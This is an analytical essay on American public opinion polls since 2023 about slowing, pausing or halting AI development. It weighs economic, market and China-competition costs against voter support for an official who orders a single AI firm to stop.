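# Public support for slowing AI and the political cost of ordering a halt

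## The political cost of a halt and how public opinion could offset it

Since 2023, polls, mostly in the United States, have found that majorities want the government to regulate artificial intelligence and want companies to develop it more slowly. A small group of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, builds the most capable models. Some researchers, and lately the heads of some of these firms, fear that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. A government that shared this fear might order a firm to stop. The official who signed the order would risk blame for lost jobs, falling markets and losing ground to China, and it is unclear whether public support for slowing AI would offset that risk.

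### Halt, pause, slowdown and regulation

A *halt* is a binding government order that makes a named firm stop training, releasing or running an AI system. The Trump administration imposed one in June 2026, when it put two Anthropic models under export controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that this forced the company to cut off access abruptly. A *pause* is a temporary stop to building more powerful AI systems, usually across the whole industry.

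A *slowdown* is any policy or choice that slows AI development without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for one in an essay of 12 September 2026. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), the essay called for international cooperation and for placing outside evaluators in the labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and that 1,134 lab employees had signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development. Ordinary regulation is milder than a slowdown because firms can carry on if they meet conditions such as safety tests or incident reports.

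Pollsters mostly ask about pauses, slowdowns and regulation, and some of their best-known questions name no policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said in October 2026 that AI was developing "too fast". Some of them might want a ban and others stricter rules for chatbots, so a majority of this kind is only indirect evidence of support for a halt. A halt also differs politically from a pause, which affects every competitor at once, because it sends one firm's customers to its rivals and gives that firm's staff and investors a grievance against a particular official.

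### What an official would fear

Officials who oppose slowing AI often cite the economy first. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, warned while in office that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and Asianet Newsable quoted him as saying, "We can't afford to go backwards." In May he made an electoral argument, saying that polls might show AI was unpopular, but growth was popular, and "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He attributed 75% of first-quarter growth to AI. Bove (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that this figure comes from information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, which contributed 1.52 percentage points of a 2% growth rate.

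That figure overstates what a halt could destroy because it includes software and research unrelated to AI, as well as machines that American firms buy abroad. National accountants add an imported server to investment and then subtract it as an import, so the purchase itself adds roughly nothing to GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter of 2026. Other estimates fall in between. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributes a third of growth to AI, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

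The more useful figure for an official is how much growth would be lost if the boom faded, which Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics put at about 0.3 percentage points in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown thought a recession unlikely, because developers would have reason to finish the data centers they had started. But Brown assumed that demand for AI services would stay firm, and a halt could make that assumption wrong by removing a large buyer of computing power. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) makes the more general point that the workers and capital now going into AI would move elsewhere rather than sit idle. That is probably right in the long run, but an official may face an election before it happens.

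AI spending by six giant cloud companies comes to more than $850 billion in 2026, up 83% on the year before, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg analysis. Officials depend on investment like this whether or not the firms lobby them, which gives business what political scientists call structural power.

Direct job losses would probably be small and local. *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reported that one developer expected a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, to employ 1,600 people at the peak of construction and 120 afterwards. Capital Economics noted that technology hiring had been limited, so a pullback would threaten few technology jobs. Opponents of a halt could cite a larger number from the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, which expects the data centers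 now planned or under construction to generate 4.7 million temporary jobs, as Bove notes.

Share prices are the larger worry. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies, including some utilities and equipment makers, and found that they made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. 凤凰网 reports that a Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds found about 44% of their stock holdings in technology. Many voters also own shares. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that about 58% of American families held stocks, directly or through funds and retirement accounts.

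The market's reaction to the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gives a rough idea of how investors might respond to a halt. Democrats had won governorships in states where data centers were spreading, and the incoming governors of Texas and Ohio had campaigned for pauses or conditional moratoriums on new ones. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026) put the loss at roughly $3 trillion. In Laidley's *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (2026), Morningstar's chief US market strategist, David Sekera, blamed the fall on fear of new restrictions.

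The fall is more alarming for anyone thinking of signing a restriction because none had taken effect that day. Still, it is weak evidence of how far a restriction would move share prices. Investors had doubted AI share prices before the vote, and EconoTimes cautioned that market coverage did not establish the election as the sole cause. Chip shares also rebounded quickly. Their main index lost 11.48% on the Thursday and was up 6.8% on the Friday.

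A fall in share prices affects even people who own no shares, because shareholders spend less. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses the standard estimate that each dollar of lost stock wealth cuts consumer spending by about two cents. A $10 trillion fall would then remove about $200 billion of spending, or 0.65% of GDP. By the same estimate, the $3 trillion loss of 5 November would have removed about $60 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, had it lasted. That would slow growth but would not come close to causing a recession by itself. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* also describes the remedy if a recession did come, which is for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates and for Congress and the president to send aid to struggling families. An official who orders a halt may have no control over interest rates or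 aid.

Competition with China would also make a halt politically harder to order. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," NPR reported. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump went on to call the industry's warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had used the China argument against state AI laws in January (Fortune, 2026), and Trump had earlier delayed an order setting up a voluntary reporting system because he did not want to threaten the American lead. Officials who raise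 China against measures this mild would very likely raise it against a halt.

On the merits, the charge of giving up America's lead over China is weaker against a halt of one firm than against a pause by all American firms, because the other firms would carry on. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind, Axios reported. If he is right, an American pause of more than six months could use up the lead, but halting one company for a few weeks could not. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China highly important.

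Blame also depends on who makes the decision. Sacks answered Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman by telling them to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission. That answer carries little political risk, because if a firm slows itself and its shares fall, voters have no official to punish.

### Salience and latent opinion

Someone can want AI to slow down and still vote based on grocery prices. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to a voter relative to other issues, especially when choosing a candidate, and it varies by place. According to Niquette and Cook, Lordstown's mayor said that four council elections in November 2025 had depended on whether the candidates opposed data centers. Residents there expected a data center near their homes and feared higher electricity and water bills. The benefit of halting an AI company in San Francisco is less tangible to most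 supporters, because the halt would prevent a harm they have not yet experienced.

*Latent opinion* is the opinion voters would form if an event or an opponent's campaign drew their attention to an issue. Most people have probably never considered whether the Commerce Department should be able to switch off a company's AI model. They might form an opinion quickly after an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, or after a month of advertisements about their retirement accounts. An experienced official will try to predict this later opinion, but current polls could overstate or understate future support for a halt.

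### The official's sum

A simple calculation shows how these pieces fit together:

- Votes gained = the share of voters who want the halt × the fraction of them who would switch to the official because of it.
- Votes lost = the share of voters who suffer a loss × the fraction of them who would switch away because of it.

Suppose that 64% of voters want the halt and that 2% of them would switch their votes to the official who orders it. The official would gain 1.3 percentage points. Suppose also that 10% of voters would lose a job or a good part of their savings, and that 30% of them would switch away. The official would lose 3 points and end up 1.7 points worse off, even though nearly two-thirds of voters support the policy. These numbers are invented, except for the 64%, which is based on a poll and is a generous estimate because it counts everyone who finds AI "too fast" as a supporter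 of a halt.

The table changes one thing at a time. All of its figures are invented too, and the loss stays at 3 points throughout.

| Voters who want the halt | Supporters who switch to the official | Points gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2% | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 80% | 2% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 64% | 4.7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 64% | 6% | 3.8 | +0.8 |

If 2% of supporters switched their votes, even unanimous support would not cover the official's 3-point loss. With 64% support, the official would break even if about 4.7% of supporters switched (3 divided by 64). The size of the majority therefore matters less than the share of supporters who would vote on the issue. Support can grow by only a little more than half from 64% before it reaches 100%, whereas the share who switch could double or triple from 2% and still be small. At 2% switching, a campaign that raised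 support from 64% to 75% would gain the official about a fifth of a point.

The same 3-point loss could also come from smaller harms to many people, for example if half of all voters saw their savings shrink and 6% of them switched away from the official. This calculation ignores turnout, donations and voters who dislike the halt without losing anything by it. It also counts supporters of the halt who already vote for the official and so cannot switch to them. A Democratic official probably has more of these voters already, because about three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

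Estimating the fraction who would switch is much harder than estimating the majority, partly because of how pollsters find respondents. In a *probability sample*, they draw people at random from the population, so they can calculate how far chance alone might have moved the result. An *opt-in panel* is made up of people who volunteered to take online polls, and pollsters weight their answers to make the group resemble the population in age, education and so on. Weighting cannot guarantee that the volunteers think like other people of the same age and education. An error of a few points hardly matters for a majority of 64%. But in a poll of 1,000 people with 640 supporters, 2% of supporters is 13 respondents and 4.7% is 30, so a couple of dozen volunteers who answer carelessly could make a losing policy look like a winning one.

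## What polls have found since 2023

Pollsters who recruit respondents in very different ways have reported similar majorities. Most ask whether AI is moving too fast or whether people would support a pause or slowdown. None of the questions below is about halting a single firm.

### The first polls, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. YouGov soon asked Americans about the idea, using three versions of the question. Depending on the wording, 58% to 61% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it.

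Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, repeated YouGov's poll on 14 April with 2,444 adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. One YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, whereas Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. They thought their more neutral wording might explain the lower support. That is plausible, but one YouGov version also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support, so differences between the samples may account for part of the gap.

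The 51% may not reflect firm support for a pause. Elsey and Moss warned that the subject was new to most people, who might be giving "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Regulation was already more popular than a pause, with 70% wanting a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

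A simpler question produced a larger majority that August. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, YouGov asked voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up.

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2023. In it, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. But 69% supported a six-month pause, so at least a fifth of respondents supported a pause without having said that AI development was too fast.

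*Acquiescence bias*, respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown, may explain some of this. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, which should leave at most 29% opposed. But when the Sentience Institute asked whether respondents opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. If everyone took a side and the bias inflated both figures equally, it added 4 points to each, and the true split was 67% to 33%, still about two to one in favor.

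The main result from 2024 concerns regulation and provides little evidence of views on pace. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Pew survey from that year in which 58% said the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far. Someone worried about faked videos or biased hiring software could easily be in the 58% without wanting to slow the most capable models.

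In summer 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation was stronger. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% were in favor and 16% against. About 36% of all respondents were strongly in favor and 5% strongly opposed. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause but not that other experts disagreed, which probably increased support.

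The Future of Life Institute commissioned its own survey of 2,000 adults that autumn. According to the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would perform as well as skilled professionals, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. The descriptions named companies trying to build such systems and called the idea controversial. Respondents also rated several approaches to developing advanced AI. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe.

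Respondents could support more than one approach, and at least 37% must have supported both of these (73 plus 64, minus 100). Many of them may have wanted AI under tight control and not cared much which policy achieved it. Some answers look less considered. Among the 15% who knew least about what AI can already do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group supported unrestricted development.

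In response to another question in the survey, the same share (64%) said that companies should never develop superhuman AI (30%) or should wait until it was safe and controllable. A year later, shortly before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building such systems.

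### The 2026 polls

News organizations and research centers repeatedly asked about the pace of AI in 2026. In January, six in ten registered voters told Fox News (2026) that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of adults held that view in February. In March, Ipsos found that 66% of respondents agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen.

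Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 51% said AI was developing faster than they had *expected*. This figure looks similar, but it should not count as support for slowing down, because someone delighted by the progress could give the same answer.

In a YouGov poll for The Economist on 9–11 May, 71% said AI was advancing too fast, the highest figure of the year. Three weeks later, a similar question got 65%. Few people are likely to have changed their minds in that time, so the difference probably reflects the different wording and ordinary sampling error.

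Several more polls appeared in September, around the time of Amodei's essay. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described one commissioned for a new organization launched by Alex Bores. Bores had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a leading target. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, though AI came last among the 13 issues they were asked about.

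AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and published the results in October. In that poll, 64% said "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose among four things that AI companies might do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

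The Quinnipiac result matters for an official considering a halt. About three-quarters of Americans chose to slow or stop AI, but only a minority chose to stop it, even though that option was temporary and tied to safety. Caution was also more popular than stopping in other questions that offered a choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described respondents to its September poll as wanting to slow AI but not stop it. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative.

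The table collects the results on pace and on pauses. It gives the substance of each question, since wordings differ.

| Poll | Who paid | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults, online | Support a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Voters, opt-in panel | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
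| AIMS, 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults, online | Pace of AI development? Support a six-month pause? | 49% too fast; 69% support a pause |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults, mixed recruitment | Pause until regulation is stronger? | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, text message and panel | Immediate pause until proven safe? Slow, heavily regulated development? | 64% support a pause; 73% support slow development |
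| Fox News, January 2026 | Fox News | 1,005 registered voters, random | Pace of AI use? | 60% too quickly, 6% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Adults, random | Pace of AI's advance? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, random | Faster than you expected? | 51% faster, 38% as expected |
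| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | The Economist | Adults, opt-in panel | Pace of AI's advance? | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | The Economist | Adults, opt-in panel | Pace of AI's advance? | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Gold, September 2026 | Alex Bores's organization | 1,502 registered voters | Pace of AI? | 50% too fast |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AP and NORC | 2,140 adults, random | Pace of AI development? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
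| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults | What should AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

### What people want from government

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to protect American workers, and roughly the same share said so about keeping AI under human control. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half gave it to promoting innovation, Fortune reported. A safety halt would most directly serve the goal of keeping AI under human control. Protecting workers could count for or against a halt, because workers who fear being replaced by AI might welcome one, while those who build data centers would not.

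More people express fear of extinction when the question is mild than when it is blunt. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the later of the two YouGov polls, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). The public would probably be more receptive to an official who justified a halt by the danger of misuse than to one who talked about AI escaping control.

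Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. An official of either party could therefore try to win voters over on AI, but would start with little trust. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

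Distrust of government may reduce support for slowing AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in the AIMS data that people who trusted government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The data come from a single year and show only a correlation, so they cannot show that a more trusted government would win more support. They suggest that support for a halt could depend on who orders it.

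### What has stayed the same and what has moved

In the three 2026 polls that used random samples and asked about the pace of AI, 60%, 63% and 64% of respondents said "too fast". The four-point difference between Fox News in January and AP-NORC in September is about what chance alone could produce with samples of that size. Fox also interviewed registered voters instead of all adults and asked about the *use* of AI. These polls are therefore not good evidence that the share rose during 2026.

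Few people want AI to move faster, and the share saying "too slow" never exceeded 8%. Both "too slow" and "about right" were more common in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone gave an opinion, than in the Pew poll, where 16% said they were not sure. "About right" drew 27% in the AP-NORC poll and 19% in the Pew poll, while the share saying "too fast" was nearly the same in both. The polls differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that people who are unsure would mostly say "about right" or "too slow" if pressed. If so, the "too fast" majority would not grow as undecided people formed an opinion.

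The share of people who say AI is developing too fast has probably grown. It was 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey and 63% in Pew's 2026 survey, while the share content with the pace fell from 30% to 19% and the unsure share barely changed. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two organizations used different samples and wordings. Support for a pause shows no clear trend. It ranged from 51% to 69% in 2023, and both 2025 results fall within that range.

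Polls that repeated the same question have found that opinion of AI can move in either direction. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey series run with Bentley University, the share saying that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's own daily lives, and the share saying so rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 before easing to 53% in September. Quinnipiac also found that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% over the year to March 2026. The negative share in Gallup's series fell by nearly a quarter between 2023 and 2025, so today's mood may not last until an election two years away.

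### Party, age and sex

The gap between the parties is the least settled of the group differences. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found no party gap in support for a pause, and suggested that respondents might have imagined companies pausing without government involvement. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points.

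Trump publicly rejected a slowdown between those two polls, and Republicans may have followed him, but this is a guess because the polls used different samples and wordings. If it is right, a Republican official who ordered a halt against Trump's wishes could expect less support from Republican voters than the spring polls implied, although a majority of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast.

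Women are more cautious than men in almost every poll that reports the difference. Elsey and Moss found opposition to a pause about 1.5 times as common among men as among women. Fox News found women more likely to answer "too quickly", and in a March Quinnipiac poll, 56% of women and 45% of men said AI was moving faster than they had expected. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, men made up 64% of the minority who were comfortable with how companies were developing expert-level AI.

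Older people used to be more cautious about AI than younger people. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in 2023, and Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too quickly. The AP-NORC poll found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than people aged 60 or over. Young people's views have probably changed, since Gallup found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who say that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

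Concern about job losses is a likely reason. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 75% of the same age group expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 62% a year earlier. Young adults vote less than older ones, so their change of mind would help an official less than its size suggests.

### Campaign groups and other sponsors

Polls by advocacy groups have not consistently found more support for restrictions than other polls, although the groups have an interest in finding it. Among 2026 polls on the pace of AI, the one for Bores's organization had the lowest result, 10 to 21 points below those from the news organizations and Pew. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for a pause, slightly below the 67% in a Verasight poll that had no outside sponsor. The AI Policy Institute's 72% in 2023 was high, but its question offered a choice between "slow down" and "speed up", and very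 few people want to speed up.

The sponsor's influence probably shows more in which questions get asked and how the answers are presented. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, a subject most people rarely think about, and called the 73% support for heavily regulated development "overwhelming". Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, reported one poll's support for a particular bill under the headline *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Groups can also withhold disappointing results, so readers cannot know how representative the published polls are.

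University and media pollsters have less reason to favor a particular result, and several of them used random samples. Their polls support the claim that about six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast. The evidence that a similar majority wants a pause is weaker, because much of it comes from online panels and from organizations with an interest in AI policy.

### Britain and other countries

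There is little evidence from outside the United States, and most of the best-known surveys are about something other than the pace of AI development. In Britain, a YouGov poll in January 2025 found that 60% favored outlawing AI smarter than humans. This resembles the American results on superhuman AI, but it is a single poll, conducted for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI. A larger survey by two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. That result does not show whether people would accept slower development.

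Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries is the broadest comparison. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% in the United States, one of the most worried countries surveyed. American majorities for slowing AI are therefore a poor guide to opinion in other countries, where support may well be lower.

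## Four views of what public support is worth

Most people who draw political lessons from these polls accept that the majorities exist. They disagree about what the majorities would be worth to an official who ordered a halt, and their positions fall roughly into four views:

- *The mandate view*: a large, lasting and bipartisan majority makes a halt affordable, and voters would reward the official.
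- *The shallow-support view*: few people vote on AI, and approval of a halt would fall once jobs and savings did.
- *The safeguards view*: people want enforceable rules, so opinion lowers the cost of limited or conditional halts only.
- *The business-power view*: majorities matter little, because officials depend on investment and face organized interests.

Most people who hold these views were writing about regulation, a pause or a ban on superhuman AI, also called superintelligence. Applying their arguments to halting one firm requires an extra premise. The word "added" marks each premise that goes beyond what the people named have argued.

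### The mandate view

1. Large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want AI development slowed, or stopped until it is safe.
2. These majorities have lasted for years, and the industry's campaigns have not broken them.
3. Voters reward officials who side with them on AI and punish officials who side with the industry.
4. (Added) Voters would see the halt of a dangerous firm as siding with them, and the reward would exceed the votes lost to unemployment and falling share prices.

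So an official who thinks a halt is necessary can afford to order one.

There is good evidence that the majority is bipartisan. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans.

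The claim that such majorities last is harder to support. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) describes opinion as consistent across a decade of polls, but the oldest poll it lists is from December 2021. Public Citizen also argues that Americans remain "unconvinced" despite AI companies' heavy spending on lobbying. That may be true so far, but the industry has not yet had to campaign against a halt.

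People who cite the majorities differ over whether officials would gain votes. The Future of Life Institute called its 2025 survey "a clear mandate for policymakers" to advance cautiously, which is a claim about what officials should do. Public Citizen comes closer to an electoral claim when it warns lawmakers who side with the industry that the public is against them. Casar came closer still when he urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people, in an interview recounted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, told The Verge that AI was "a great issue to run on".

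Sanders argues mainly that superintelligence is dangerous. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that he has cited polls to urge Congress to choose voters over Big Tech. But when he presented the bill, he asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that could act independently of human control (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That argument would hold even if legislators lost votes by supporting the bill.

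Several surveys have asked people how AI would affect their vote. Public Citizen's memo cites a January 2024 poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. In a later poll that Common Dreams reported, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less inclined to support Democrats in Congress who vote to block state AI rules. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* also found people willing to vote against candidates over the issue.

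These answers show which way AI would push a vote but give little indication of how strongly. A respondent who hears about only one issue has no reason to weigh it against taxes, abortion or party loyalty. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which studies public opinion, published a more careful version of the claim, describing "real potential rewards to either party" if that party convinces the public it has the right approach.

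Advocates could also reply that the costs are exaggerated. Testifying for Public Citizen before a House committee, Branch (2025) rejected the premise that regulation and competitiveness conflict. That is plausible for safety tests or incident reports, which firms can complete while they keep operating, but much less plausible for a halt, which takes away a firm's product or its next model.

Other politicians have not acted as if the reward were obvious. After Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on new data centers in March 2026, Democrats publicly rejected it as "China First" and "idiocy", BeInCrypto reports. Carson would probably say they misjudged the public, since he thinks most politicians are "just now waking up" to how strongly people feel about guardrails, though they may have been right. The reward could also depend on who gives the order. Public Citizen's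 memo cites a Fox News poll in which only one in ten voters thought the president should regulate AI.

### The shallow-support view

1. Hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of AI.
2. Most people judge AI policies in the abstract, and their opinions can change quickly when the effects become real.
3. If AI does become a leading issue, opinion about it will follow the economy more than the merits of any policy.
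4. (Added) A halt would cost jobs and savings quickly, while the disaster it prevented would stay invisible.

So approval would fall when the official most needed it.

This argument combines the work of people who do not all share its conclusion. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove votes in the midterms. Buchanan added that when pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. His remarks support the claim that few people vote on AI, but in them he does not predict that people would turn against a crackdown that hurt them.

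Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, makes the point about sudden changes of opinion in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). He argues that the dangers of AI stay theoretical until people see them in their own lives. He compares this to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it came.

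Jain used the comparison to suggest how opinion might shift if AI did serious harm, a shift that would help an official who had ordered a halt. But the comparison may fit the halt itself better, because in 2022 many voters reacted against a decision that took something away from them, and a halt would do the same. This extends Jain's argument, and he would probably be wary of it, since he thinks anyone who claims to know the political implications of AI "is lying".

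In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht agrees that AI may become a leading issue but doubts that this would help people who want to slow it down. He expects politicians to attach AI to whatever voters are already angry about, which would make support for AI policy rise and fall with prices and unemployment. He writes that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail". If he is right, campaigners could make AI a leading issue and still leave the official with an unreliable majority.

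Another of Leicht's points counts against the shallow-support view. He thinks the benefits of AI are too diffuse for voters to notice, because most will arrive as slightly higher productivity or as drugs that took years to develop. Voters may therefore not miss these gains after a halt. But they would notice a sudden fall in their retirement accounts, so the official's risk depends heavily on how markets react in the first few weeks.

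Losses could also divide the people who support slowing AI. People who fear losing their jobs to AI and people who fear human extinction can both support a halt, but if it causes layoffs, only the first group has a reason to change sides. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the same Newsweek event as Buchanan that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling could lead voters to turn against an official who caused more disruption.

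Critics of AI regulation do not necessarily think public support is shallow. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that light rules could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. That supports the claim that heavier restrictions would harm innovation, but it does not depend on public support being shallow. Londono also sees an appetite for heavy-handed regulation among members of the new Congress.

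### The safeguards view

1. Most voters prefer mandatory safety standards both to a ban on more powerful AI and to no regulation.
2. A ban wins a majority when the only alternative is no regulation, so much of its support comes from people who are rejecting the absence of rules.
3. (Added) Voters would see an open-ended halt as a ban, but would see a halt that ended when the firm met a safety condition as the enforcement of a standard.

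So public opinion lowers the cost of limited and conditional halts and does little for any other kind.

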